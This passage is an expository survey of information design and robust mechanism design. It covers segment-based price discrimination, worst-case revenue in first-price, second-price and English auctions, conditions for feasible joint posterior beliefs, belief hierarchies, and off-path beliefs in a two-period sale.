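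Bergemann and colleagues avoid this jump by moving redundant signals out of the information structure and into the definition of equilibrium. They use a *belief-invariant* BCE, in which the probability of a player's action may depend on that player's own signal but not on the state or the others' signals. The players' actions can still be correlated with one another and with the state. The coin-toss rule for the matching game is belief-invariant because each player chooses α half the time in either state. The payoff of 1 is therefore available under the null structure too. They also prove that any information structure can be closely approximated by one in which each player has finitely many signals, each leading to a different belief about the state. A designer can therefore use slightly informative signals to come as close as they like to what redundant signals would achieve.

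## Comparing selling mechanisms when buyers' information is unknown, 2015–2019

A seller who chooses between a posted price and an auction is choosing a game for the buyers to play, often without knowing what information they have. Economists use the term *mechanism* for the rules that determine who gets the good and who pays what, given the buyers' bids or other messages. Bergemann and Morris, with the economist Benjamin Brooks, found a way to compare mechanisms without guessing what the buyers know. They fix the probability distribution of the good's value to each buyer, let the buyers' information vary in every way consistent with that distribution, and ask which outcomes each mechanism can produce. A mechanism and a distribution of values together define a basic game, so these outcomes are its Bayes correlated equilibria (BCE).

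### A monopolist with data about its customers

The simplest mechanism is a posted price. Here the buyers know their own values, and the seller's information about them varies. Suppose a third of customers value a good at 1, a third at 2 and a third at 3. Each wants one unit, and the good costs nothing to make. A seller who must charge everyone the same price earns 1 per customer at a price of 1, 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 at a price of 2, and 1 at a price of 3, so the seller charges 2. Customers with value 3 gain 1 each, so consumer surplus is 1/3 per customer. Customers with value 1 don't buy, so total surplus is 5/3 per customer instead of the maximum of 2.

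Now suppose that the seller gets data that divide the market into segments, and can charge each segment its own price. Economists call this third-degree price discrimination. Bergemann and Morris use these segments in their survey:

| Segment | Share with value 1 | Share with value 2 | Share with value 3 | Size of segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
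| {2} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |

(The survey prints the label {1} for the last segment, but all its customers have value 2.)

A segment is a posterior belief about a customer's value, so Bayes plausibility requires the segments to average to the whole market. They do, because customers with value 1 make up 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of the market, those with value 2 make up 1/9 + 1/18 + 1/6 = 1/3, and those with value 3 make up 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3.

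In the first segment, the seller earns 1 per customer at any of the three prices. In the second, the seller earns 2 at a price of 2 or 3, and in the third, 2 at a price of 2. Total profit is 2/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 2 = 4/3, exactly what the seller earned without data. But the seller is indifferent between several prices, and the customers are not:

| Prices in the three segments | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
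|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value present: 1, 2, 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Always 2 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Highest value present: 3, 3, 2 | 4/3 | 0 | 4/3 |

The same data can thus double consumer surplus or eliminate it. This doesn't depend on ties, because a small change in the segments would make the seller strictly prefer the lower prices while reducing consumer surplus only slightly.

Three limits apply whatever data the seller has. Consumer surplus can't be negative, since nobody has to buy. Profit can't fall below 4/3, since the seller could ignore the data. Consumer surplus and profit can't add up to more than 2. On a graph of consumer surplus against profit, these limits enclose a triangle with corners at (0, 4/3), (2/3, 4/3) and (0, 2). In *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2013; journal version 2015), Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved that each point in the triangle can be achieved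 by some segmentation, and that the same is true for any distribution of values.

### Why such segments always exist

For any market with K possible values, the markets in which the original monopoly price is still optimal form a convex set, because the conditions that define the set are linear in the shares of customers with each value. The original market belongs to this set, so it is a weighted average of the set's corners, and those corners can serve as segments.

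At a corner, K of the conditions hold with equality. One is that the shares add up to 1. The other K − 1 must come from the K − 1 values other than the monopoly price. For each of these values, there are two possible equalities: either no customer has that value, or charging it is as profitable as charging the monopoly price. Both can't hold for the same value, because a price that matches nobody's value is never best. The seller could raise it without losing a sale, or lower it if it was too high to sell anything. Each value therefore accounts for exactly one equality, so at every corner the seller is indifferent between charging any of the values present. The monopoly price is always one of them, which is why profit doesn't change.

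If the seller charges the lowest value in each segment, consumers get all the surplus above the monopoly profit, and if it charges the highest, they get nothing. Telling the seller each customer's exact value gives the third corner of the triangle. Mixing these cases achieves every other point in the triangle.

Bergemann and colleagues also show how to reach the consumers' best outcome, which takes only two segments in the example. The first contains all the customers with value 1 and half of the others, so the shares of values 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Prices of 1 and 2 both earn 1 per customer there. The second segment is the remaining third of the market, split evenly between values 2 and 3, and its best price is 2. Profit is again 4/3 and consumer surplus 2/3, and nobody pays more than the old price of 2.

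An internet company that wanted to benefit its users could release data of this kind to sellers, but it would first have to learn the users' values. Although the scheme is best for consumers as a group, some users could gain by understating their values. Under the recipe, a user with value 3 pays 1 or 2 with equal probability, but would always pay 1 by passing for a user with value 1.

Earlier research studied the effects of particular segmentations. In 1920 Arthur Pigou showed that dividing a market in two leaves output unchanged and lowers total surplus if demand is linear in both parts and the seller serves both at a uniform price. The triangle shows how much such conclusions depend on the assumed segments. An analyst who knows only the distribution of values can conclude almost nothing about who gains from price discrimination.

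The theorem extends only partly to markets where customers can want more than one unit and the seller offers bundles of different sizes. The set of possible outcomes is still large, but no segmentation holds profit to its minimum while leaving consumers with nothing. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, corrected a side claim in the original paper, that one can always merge segments until each price applies to only one. If values 1 and 2 are equally common and the seller tosses a coin to choose between them as prices, the customers who face each price have the same mix of values, and the paper's definition of a segment doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The main theorem still holds. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, drops the assumption that the distribution of values is known. If values are known only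 to lie between 0 and some maximum, consumer surplus can be at most 1/e of that maximum, or about 37 per cent.

### Buyers who are unsure what the good is worth

Posted prices are riskier for the seller when buyers don't know their own values. Suppose that a single buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1. If the buyer knows it, the best price is 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. But if the buyer knows nothing, the good is worth 1/2 to them on average, so at that price they are indifferent and may never buy. Du (2016), in *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation*, works out the worst case for a lower price p, in which the buyer learns only whether the value is above or below 2p. If it is below, the good is worth p on average and the buyer may refuse, so the seller earns p(1 − 2p). The best price is then 1/4, which guarantees the seller 1/8 on average.

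Competition between buyers helps the seller. In a *first-price auction*, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose that two bidders have a *common value*, meaning the good is worth the same amount v to both, as an oil field might be. Let v again be uniform between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2. If both bidders know v, they both bid v, and revenue averages 1/2. If they know only the distribution of v, they both bid 1/2, so average revenue is the same.

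Private information lowers revenue. Suppose bidder 1 knows v and bidder 2 knows nothing. In equilibrium, bidder 1 bids v/2 and bidder 2 bids an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/2. Bidder 2 breaks even at every such bid, because a bid of m wins only when v is below 2m, and v then averages m. The two bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1/2, so the higher one, which is the seller's revenue, averages 1/3. Bidder 1 keeps the remaining 1/6.

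### How low can the bids go?

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, found the lowest distribution of winning bids over all information structures and equilibria. If winning bids are too low, some bidder can gain by bidding more. In a short 2018 introduction to the paper, Bergemann and colleagues show that it is enough to consider what they call uniform upward deviations, in which a bidder picks an amount b, bids b whenever they would have bid less, and otherwise bids as before.

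Suppose that the two bidders are equally likely to win and never tie, although the full proof doesn't require this. For any given distribution of winning bids, bidders are least tempted to overbid if low winning bids go with low values. So to find the lowest bids, we can assume that the winning bid is an increasing function β(v) of the value.

Let a bidder deviate up to β(w). This makes a difference only when v is below w. In half of those cases the bidder would have won anyway, and now pays β(w) instead of β(v). In the other half the bidder wins a good that would have gone to the rival, for a gain of v − β(w). When v is below w, it averages w/2. Write B(w) for the average winning bid in those cases. The deviation doesn't pay if

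w/2 − β(w) ≤ β(w) − B(w), or β(w) ≥ w/4 + B(w)/2.

Since bids can't be negative, β(w) must be at least w/4. Then the average B(w) is at least w/8, so β(w) must be at least w/4 + w/16. Substituting each new bound into the inequality adds the next term of the series w/4 + w/16 + w/64 + …, which sums to w/3. The winning bid therefore averages at least 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. More precisely, in any equilibrium under any information structure, the winning bid is below x with probability at most 3x.

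One information structure attains this bound. The bidders get independent signals between 0 and 1, each with probability √x of being below x, and the value equals the higher signal. The higher signal is below x with probability √x × √x = x, so the value is uniform, as required. In equilibrium, a bidder with signal s bids s/3. The winning bid is v/3, so expected revenue is 1/6.

To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose that a bidder with signal s bids s′/3 instead. If s′ is below s, the bidder wins with probability √s′ and gets a good worth s, so the expected payoff is (s − s′/3)√s′, which rises with s′ up to s. If s′ is above s, the bidder also wins some auctions in which the rival has the higher signal, and the good is then worth the rival's signal. The expected payoff is then (2/3)s√s, which doesn't depend on s′, because the value of the extra wins exactly covers the higher price. The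 bidder is therefore indifferent between the equilibrium bid and every higher bid that a rival might make.

Bids are low in this equilibrium because of an extreme *winner's curse*, the bad news about a good's value that comes with outbidding everyone else. A bidder with a signal of 0.25 knows the good is worth at least 0.25 and expects it to be worth about 0.42, but bids only 0.083. If that bidder wins, the rival's signal must have been lower, so the good is worth exactly 0.25.

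### More bidders and different values

The theorem covers any number of bidders N and allows their values to differ, provided that the distribution of values is symmetric across bidders. In the worst information structure, the bidder with the highest value gets the highest signal, which equals the average of the other bidders' values. Minimum revenue is the expected second-highest signal. For a common value that is uniform between 0 and 1, minimum revenue is (N − 1)/(4N − 2), which is 1/5 with three bidders and approaches 1/4, half the good's expected value, as N grows. Du notes that other mechanisms can guarantee the seller a larger share.

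Suppose instead that two bidders have independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1. If each knows only their own value, revenue is 1/3. Under the information that is worst for the seller, it falls to about 0.096. The bidder who values the good more still wins it, which helps keep bids down because the loser has little reason to bid higher.

Under other information structures, the bidder who values the good less always wins. For example, if each bidder sees only the rival's value and bids half of it, the bidder with the lower value sees the higher number and bids more. Neither can gain by changing their bid, because whatever price a bidder wins at, the good is worth that price to them on average. (The 2018 introduction has them bid the full amount they see, but then the winner would always lose money.) Total surplus is 1/3, compared with 2/3 if the good always went to the bidder who values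 it more. The range of outcomes is much narrower if bidders know at least their own values.

### Ranking auctions by their guarantees

A mechanism's *revenue guarantee* is its lowest expected revenue over all allowed information structures and equilibria. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris used it in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence* (2019) to compare the first-price auction with other common formats, such as the *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and the *English auction*, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left.

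In the example with a common value, the first-price auction guarantees revenue of 1/6 and the second-price auction guarantees none. Suppose again that bidder 1 knows v and bidder 2 knows nothing. In the second-price auction, bidding v is optimal for bidder 1. Bidder 2 would then pay what the good is worth if it won, so bidding 0 is as good as any other bid. If bidder 2 bids 0, bidder 1 wins and pays nothing.

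This equilibrium may seem strange, but neither bidder uses a *weakly dominated* strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Game theorists often rule out such strategies. Bergemann and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on strange equilibria. It uses the earlier information structure, in which the value is the higher of two independent signals. In the second-price auction, it is an equilibrium for each bidder to bid their own signal. Bidding less risks losing a good worth at least that much. Bidding more wins extra auctions only when the rival's signal is higher, and the price then equals the value, so the bidder gains nothing. Revenue is the average of the lower signal, which is 1/6, the same as in the first-price auction.

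The argument extends to every standard auction, in which the highest bidder wins and, if bidders have independent private values drawn from the same distribution, there is an equilibrium where they all bid by the same strictly increasing rule. Under the worst information for the first-price auction, bidders can follow that rule as if their signals were their values, although the good is worth more than the signal to at least one of them. Roger Myerson's 1981 revenue equivalence theorem then implies that no standard auction earns more in this equilibrium than the first-price auction. So the first-price auction has the highest guarantee of any standard auction, including the all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. A small extension of the result covers the English auction.

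### When the guarantees are equal

An older result ranks the auctions in the opposite order. In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) studied *affiliated* signals, which roughly means that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely, or at least no less likely. They found that English auctions bring higher average prices than second-price auctions, which bring higher average prices than first-price auctions if bidders are risk-neutral. Second-price auctions bring higher prices than first-price auctions because the winner's payment depends on a rival's signal, which tends to be high when the winner's own is. The winner therefore keeps less of the profit from private information.

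Bergemann and colleagues also compute the guarantees under Milgrom and Weber's conditions. They require a common value, signals that are affiliated and symmetric across bidders, and an expected value that never falls when any signal rises. They consider only equilibria in which all bidders use the same strictly increasing bidding rule. Under these restrictions, the first-price, second-price and English auctions all have the same guarantee, 1/6 in the example.

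The proof combines the two rankings. The worst information structure for the first-price auction meets the conditions, because independent signals count as affiliated and the higher of two signals never falls when either rises. All three formats earn 1/6 under this structure, so none can guarantee more. The first-price auction never earns less than 1/6, and by Milgrom and Weber's ranking, the second-price and English auctions earn at least as much as the first-price auction under any information that meets the conditions. Each format's guarantee is therefore exactly 1/6.

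Equal guarantees don't imply equal revenue in a given setting, because a guarantee describes only the worst case. Suppose that each bidder gets a rating of the good, produced as follows. Draw two random numbers between 0 and 1. With probability v, the rating is the larger number, and otherwise it is the smaller. The two bidders' ratings are independent once v is given. These signals are affiliated, and Milgrom and Weber's bidding rules give a revenue of about 0.413 in the second-price auction and 0.407 in the first-price auction. Both figures are far above the common guarantee, and the second-price auction is slightly ahead. The comparison looks different under other information, even with weakly dominated strategies excluded:

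| What the bidders know | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each has a rating | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| One knows the value, the other nothing | 1/3 | anything from 0 to 1/2 |
| The value is the higher of two independent signals | 1/6 | 1/6 if bids rise with signals |

A seller confident that the conditions hold has no reason to prefer the first-price auction, since the other two are never worse and often better. If the seller doubts the conditions, the first-price auction has the advantage that its guarantee stays at 1/6 without symmetry, affiliation or the choice of equilibrium, because that bound already covers all information and all equilibria. The guarantees of the second-price and English auctions can only fall as these restrictions are dropped, and they fall to zero when all of them are dropped.

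With a common value, the tie still holds if the seller sets the same minimum bid in all three auctions. It also extends to values that differ between bidders, although the worst information structure then no longer meets Milgrom and Weber's conditions. With two independent uniform values, for example, a bidder with signal s expects the good to be worth (1 + s)/2 if the rival's signal is below s, and the rival's signal if it is above s. The expected value therefore drops as the rival's signal passes s, and the second-price auction has one equilibrium in which bidders bid s and another in which they bid (1 + s)/2. Bergemann and colleagues establish the tie in this setting by widening the conditions to allow such drops and selecting the equilibrium with the lower bids.

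### When bidders know their own values

The case for the first-price auction depends entirely on the possibility that bidders are unsure what the good is worth to them. If each bidder knows their own value, bidding it in a second-price auction is never worse than any other bid, whatever the other bidders know or do. If bidders also avoid dominated strategies, the price is always the second-highest value, and information about rivals does not affect revenue.

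The first-price auction can't guarantee more than this. If the bidders all know one another's values, competition drives the winning bid to the second-highest value, so revenue is the same as in the second-price auction. Bergemann and colleagues also cite examples with two possible values in which partial information about rivals reduces first-price revenue below the second-price level. The ranking therefore reverses, but only if the seller trusts bidders to avoid dominated strategies. Otherwise, one bidder might bid far above any possible value while the rest bid zero, which is an equilibrium of the second-price auction even when everyone knows their own value. Colluding bidders could take turns winning this way.

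A seller who is sure of the bidders' information may still be unsure of the distribution of their values. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that bidders know their own values and defines a mechanism's "revenue guarantee" as its lowest revenue over the possible distributions. If the seller knows only the expected second-highest value, a second-price auction without a minimum bid earns exactly that amount, and no other mechanism can guarantee more. If the seller knows only the expected highest value, the best choice is a second-price auction with a random minimum bid.

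## Which posterior beliefs several players can hold together, 2020–2021

In the pricing problem, any segments that averaged back to the whole market were possible, because only the seller received information. When two players learn about the same thing, it isn't enough for each player's posteriors to average to the prior. Suppose that a project is good or bad with equal probability, and let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that two players give to the good state after seeing their signals. If (x₁, x₂) were (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half, each player's posteriors would average to 1/2. But one player would always be certain that the project is good while the other was certain that it is bad. A player who applies Bayes' rule to a correct prior is never certain of something false, so no signals can produce these beliefs.

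In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020), Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues call a joint distribution of posteriors *feasible* if some information structure produces it. There is an exact test of feasibility for two players and two states.

### The condition for two players

Two players' posteriors can be set out in a table, with a row for each posterior of player 1, a column for each posterior of player 2, and the probability of each pair in its cell. An information structure divides the probability in each cell between the good state and the bad one. The good state's share of each row or column must equal the posterior for that row or column, so in the row for x₁ = 0.8 it must get 80 per cent of the total. Meeting all these requirements at once is difficult because the division of each cell affects both its row and its column.

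Let A be any set of posteriors for player 1 and B any set for player 2. Write G₁(A) for the sum of x Pr(x₁ = x) over the posteriors x in A, and G₂(B) for the same sum for player 2. The distribution is feasible if and only if, for every choice of A and B,

Pr(x₁ in A, x₂ not in B) ≥ G₁(A) − G₂(B) ≥ −Pr(x₁ not in A, x₂ in B).

When player 1's posterior is x, the state is good with probability x, so G₁(A) is the probability that the state is good and player 1's posterior is in A. G₁(A) can exceed G₂(B) by at most the probability that the state is good, x₁ is in A and x₂ is outside B, which is no greater than the term on the left. The inequality on the right follows by swapping the players.

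In the example, if A = {1} and B = {0}, the left-hand term is 0 because these posteriors always occur together. But G₁(A) = 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 and G₂(B) = 0 × 1/2 = 0, so their difference is 1/2 and the first inequality fails. If A and B contain all the posteriors, both outer terms are 0, so the two players' posteriors must have the same average, which is the prior.

It is harder to show that the condition is also sufficient. The good-state probability in each row and each column must add up to a fixed amount, and no cell can hold more of it than the cell's total probability. This is a problem of flow through a network from rows to columns. It has a solution unless there is a bottleneck, and the inequalities rule out every bottleneck. Arieli and colleagues credit the result to a 1995 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera on how to combine experts' opinions.

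Checking only intervals of posteriors can miss a violation. In one of Arieli and colleagues' examples, player 1's posterior is 0.225 or 0.75 exactly when player 2's is 0.5. The rest of the time, player 1's is 0.475, which lies between 0.225 and 0.75, and player 2's is 0 or 1. Every pair of intervals passes the test. But when player 2's posterior is 0.5, player 1's posteriors average 0.5013 rather than 0.5, so the distribution is infeasible.

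### Agreeing to disagree

The contradiction in that example follows from Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. In the condition above, suppose that x₁ is in A exactly when x₂ is in B. Whenever both are, this is common knowledge. The outer terms are then 0, so the players' average beliefs must be equal. Arieli and colleagues therefore read the full condition as a quantitative agreement theorem, in which the outer terms measure how far the players are from common knowledge and limit how much they can disagree.

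The quantitative version rules out more than Aumann's theorem does. Suppose that the prior is even and each player has a consultant who is right 80 per cent of the time, so each posterior is 0.8 or 0.2. Consultants with independent errors agree 68 per cent of the time. If the two consultants agreed only half the time, neither player would ever be sure of the other's posterior, so Aumann's theorem wouldn't apply. But with A = {0.8} and B = {0.2}, the quantitative condition requires both posteriors to be 0.8 with probability at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The same holds for 0.2, so the consultants must agree at least 60 per cent of the time. This is because one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, and each is wrong only 20 per cent of the time.

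Less accurate consultants can disagree more. If each is right 75 per cent of the time, the two posteriors can be statistically independent. If each is right two-thirds of the time and they are never wrong together, they disagree two-thirds of the time, and a player with the higher posterior thinks the other player probably has the lower one.

Another approximate version of Aumann's theorem uses common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) recounts the result, due to Monderer and Samet and refined by Neeman, that if players' posteriors are common p-belief, they differ by at most 1 − p. Arieli and colleagues know of no formal link between that result and theirs.

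### How opposed can beliefs be?

Arieli and colleagues prove that when two states are equally likely under the prior, the covariance between two players' posteriors is never below −1/32. One way to reach this bound is to give player 1 a signal that is right three-quarters of the time, and to tell player 2 the state only when that signal is wrong. Player 1's posterior is then 3/4 or 1/4. Player 2's is 0 or 1 after hearing the state and 1/2 after hearing nothing, and the correlation between the two posteriors is −1/2.

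The proof treats random variables as vectors, with covariance as their inner product. A player's posterior is then the projection of the state onto what the player knows. All such projections lie on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the state, and the result follows from the smallest inner product of two points on that sphere. Kravchenko (2024), in *Coherent distributions*, found the lowest covariance for every prior p. It is −p(1 − p)/8 when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, and a different formula applies outside that range.

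Two players' posteriors can have a strong negative correlation even when they differ little, because correlation does not depend on the size of the difference. Suppose that the good state has probability 1/19. In the good state both players get an alert, and in the bad state only one of them does, chosen at random. An alert raises the probability of the good state to 0.1, and its absence lowers it to 0. The correlation between the posteriors is −0.9, although they never differ by more than 0.1. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, use this family of examples to show that the correlation can be arbitrarily close to −1 but never reach it. They also prove that two posteriors differ by 0.9 or more with probability at most 20 per cent. Burdzy and Soumik Pal lowered this limit to 2/11, or about 18 per cent, which is attainable. A difference of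 one half, however, can occur with certainty, as when the prior is even and one player knows the state while the other knows nothing.

This last arrangement also maximises the expected squared difference between two people's beliefs. For the expected cube of the difference, rarer but larger gaps are better. If the posteriors are (0, 2/3) and (2/3, 0) with probability 1/4 each, and (2/3, 2/3) otherwise, the expected cube is 0.148, compared with 0.125 from informing one person fully. Kravchenko finds that rarer, larger gaps become better once the exponent exceeds about 2.26.

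With one receiver and two states, a designer never needs more than two posteriors, but Kravchenko found simple quadratic objectives for two receivers whose optimal distributions need arbitrarily many. Arieli and colleagues adapted Rubinstein's e-mail game to construct a feasible distribution over infinitely many pairs of posteriors that isn't a mixture of other feasible distributions. They asked whether such a distribution could also assign zero probability to every individual pair. Cichomski and Osękowski constructed one in *On the existence of extreme coherent distributions with no atoms* (2023).

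### Three or more players

Three players may be unable to hold a set of posteriors together even if any two of them could. For example, suppose three players' posteriors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Any two players could hold these beliefs if the state is good exactly when the two posteriors add up to more than 1. A player with posterior x then correctly gives the good state probability x, because the other's posterior exceeds 1 − x with probability x.

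Three players cannot hold independent posteriors that are each uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose an asset is worth 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. A dealer sells a unit to each player whose posterior is above 2/3 and buys a unit from each player whose posterior is below 1/3, always at a price equal to that player's posterior. Every player breaks even on average, so the dealer should too. But the dealer takes in an average of 2/9 per player, net of purchases, or 2/3 in total. The dealer must supply an average of 5/9 units beyond those bought, and each costs the dealer at most 1. The dealer therefore makes at least 1/9 on average, which contradicts breaking even.

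Arieli and colleagues prove that, for any number of players and two states, a joint distribution is feasible if and only if no trading scheme of this kind guarantees the dealer a positive expected profit. Independent and identically distributed posteriors that are at all informative therefore become infeasible once there are enough players, because the dealer's income grows in proportion to the number of players, while the mismatch between purchases and sales grows only with the square root of that number.

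### From posteriors to hierarchies

Feasible posteriors are all a designer needs if each player cares only about the state and their own action. When payoffs also depend on other players' actions, these posteriors can omit information the designer needs. Suppose that each of two firms has a posterior probability of 2/3 or 1/3 that the state is good, and that all four pairs of posteriors are equally likely. The state could be certainly good when both firms are at 2/3, and good with probability 1/3 otherwise. Or it could be certainly bad when both are at 1/3, and good with probability 2/3 otherwise. The distribution of joint posteriors is the same in both cases. But the probability that a firm at 2/3 assigns to the state being good and its rival also being at 2/3 is 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. This difference would matter to a firm that profits only from investing alongside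 a rival in a good project.

Mathevet and colleagues therefore work with each player's whole hierarchy of beliefs. Player i's hierarchy, tᵢ, amounts to one belief, bᵢ(θ, t₋ᵢ|tᵢ), about the state and the other players' hierarchies. Let τ(t) be the probability of a list of hierarchies, one per player, and τᵢ(tᵢ) the probability that player i has hierarchy tᵢ. Some information structure produces τ if and only if two conditions hold:

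- *Consistency.* A single joint distribution p(θ, t) lies behind everyone's beliefs, so that p(θ, t) = τᵢ(tᵢ) bᵢ(θ, t₋ᵢ|tᵢ) for every player i.
- *Plausibility.* The sum of p(θ, t) over all t is the prior ψ(θ).

The beliefs (1, 0) and (0, 1) fail the consistency condition because the players' beliefs imply different probabilities for the event that the state is good, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Player 1's beliefs give 1/2 × 1, while player 2's give 1/2 × 0. When consistency does hold, every player's first-order beliefs have the same average, so checking plausibility for any one player is enough. Using each player's hierarchy as their signal, with π(t|θ) = p(θ, t) ÷ ψ(θ), gives the information structure. This is the single-player formula for splitting a prior, with hierarchies in place of posteriors. This description omits redundant signals, such as the parity bits, so it suits theories in which behaviour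 depends only on beliefs.

### Public and private information

A public announcement divides the possible hierarchies into groups, after which everyone knows which group they are in. Groups that can't be divided further in this way are the smallest parts of a distribution that are consistent by themselves. Every consistent distribution with finitely many hierarchies is a unique mixture of these parts, and within each part the remaining differences in information are private.

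This allows the designer to solve the problem in two steps. Each part e has an average belief μₑ about the state. For each μ, the designer first finds the best part with that average belief and records its payoff as w(μ). The designer then mixes parts with weights λ(e) that satisfy

Σ λ(e) μₑ = ψ.

This is ordinary Bayes plausibility, so the designer's best payoff is the concavification of w, evaluated at the prior. The designer chooses private information within each part and uses public information to choose between parts. With one player, each part is a single posterior, and the result reduces to Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

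The two steps can be separated because players who know they are in one part have no reason to react to what would have happened in another. The designer's payoff is then a weighted sum over the parts, whether players always choose the equilibrium that is best for the designer or always choose the worst.

### A designer who expects the worst equilibrium

We can apply this to the two firms with complementary investments. Each gets 0.55 from investing in the good state and −1 in the bad one, plus 0.1 if both invest, and the two states are equally likely under the prior. If both firms believe the good state has probability μ, investing alone yields 1.55μ − 1, and investing together yields 0.1 more. If the firms play the designer's favourite equilibrium, both invest once μ reaches 0.9/1.55, or about 0.581. If they play the designer's least favourite and have only public information, both invest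 only when μ is above 1/1.55, or about 0.645, because only then would each invest even if the other did not.

Private information lowers the second threshold. Suppose a public announcement has brought both firms' beliefs to just above 0.613. Firm 2 learns nothing more, while firm 1 privately sees a test result that moves its belief to just above 0.645 or just above 0.581, with equal chances. After the better result, firm 1 invests whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 knows this, so it expects firm 1 to invest with probability at least one half. Investing then yields firm 2 more than 1.55 × 0.613 − 1 + 0.05, which is zero, so it invests too. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will invest, so it invests even after the worse result. Both firms therefore always invest in every equilibrium.

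The designer's best plan is to split the prior publicly into 0 and the relevant threshold. The probability of reaching the threshold, and hence of investment, is 0.5 divided by the threshold:

| Equilibrium | Information | Threshold | Probability that each firm invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the designer | Public | 0.581 | 0.861 |
| Worst for the designer | Public only | 0.645 | 0.775 |
| Worst for the designer | Public, then private | 0.613 | 0.816 |

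The last figure is the limit whatever messages the designer uses. The firms reach the worst equilibrium if neither invests at first and they then switch one at a time, each only when switching raises its expected payoff. If both end up investing, the gains from the two switches add up to 0.55 + 0.65 = 1.2 in the good state and −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 in the bad one. The average gain can't be negative, so 1.2μ ≥ 1.9(1 − μ), and μ is at least 0.613. Having only one firm invest in the bad state doesn't help the designer, because the loss is then 1 per investment instead of 0.95.

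Mathevet and colleagues compute an optimal information structure for an investment game of this type. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024) study a larger class of games, in which players are more willing to take a high action when others take it. Under their condition, *sequential obedience*, each player must gain from following a recommendation even if they expect that only the players before them in a random order have done so. The sum of gains above is the game's potential. In suitable potential games, the designer should have everyone take the high action on the largest event where doing so maximises the average potential.

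### Beliefs or recommendations?

The obedience method would replace firm 1's two test results with one recommendation, since firm 1 invests after both. That is harmless if the designer can choose the equilibrium, but not if the plan must work in the worst one. Firm 1's belief would always be about 0.613, too low for it to invest alone, so the firms could again settle on not investing. The belief-based method can handle the worst case because it keeps track of why each firm invests, which ordinary obedience does not.

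If the best equilibrium is the relevant one, the obedience approach is usually more practical. With finitely many actions and states, it is a linear program that can easily include signals the players already have. But its solution is a table of probabilities, and one may have to work backwards to see what the players believe or which part of their information is public. Working directly with beliefs is more practical when the designer wants to polarise two people. The natural "action" there is a stated belief, which can be any number from 0 to 1, so the linear program is infinite, whereas the geometric argument about beliefs takes a few lines.

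For games in general, hierarchies are infinite objects, and the first of the two steps, finding the best private information for each average belief, can be very hard. One solution is to show that simple information structures suffice, as Veiel (2025) does in a chapter of *Essays on Information Economics* written with Olivier Gossner. The chapter uses rationalizability, which is weaker than equilibrium and excludes only the actions that players could not justify by any reasonable belief about one another. Under this concept, information structures described by finitely many parameters are enough to generate every possible outcome of any given game.

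## Beliefs on and off the equilibrium path, 2021–2023

So far, players have received their information before anyone acts. When they move in turn, each move can reveal information, and beliefs may change several times before the game ends. Bayes plausibility then holds at each stage, but it restricts only beliefs after events with positive probability. The analyst has some freedom to choose beliefs after other events, and an equilibrium can depend on them.

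### A sale over two periods

A seller has one unit of a durable good and two periods to sell it. The buyer values the good at 3 or 1 with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. Both discount second-period payoffs by 10 per cent. Suppose the seller asks for 3 in the first period, a high-value buyer accepts with probability one-half, and a low-value buyer refuses.

Acceptance has probability 1/4 and shows that the buyer's value is high. Refusal has probability 3/4 and lowers the probability of a high value to (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3. The average belief is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is the prior.

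This behaviour is an equilibrium. With a belief of 1/3, the seller expects to earn 1 in the second period whether the price is 3 or 1, and so is willing to keep it at 3. High-value buyers then gain nothing whether they accept or wait, so they are willing to split evenly. If more than half of them accepted, the belief after a refusal would fall below 1/3 and the seller would cut the price to 1. Each high-value buyer would then prefer to wait and gain 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

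On the equilibrium path, Bayes plausibility applies at every stage, with the current belief in place of the prior. In the second period of the sale, the seller starts with a belief of 1/3. The remaining high-value buyers accept, so the belief moves to 1 with probability 1/3 and to 0 with probability 2/3, which again averages 1/3.

### When an event has probability zero

Suppose instead that the seller asks for 1 in the first period and every buyer accepts. Acceptance leaves the belief at 1/2, and refusal is off path. If x is the belief after a refusal, the averaging condition is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × x = 1/2, which is true for any x. Here the value of x makes no difference, because a high-value buyer gains 2 by accepting and at most 1.8 by waiting.

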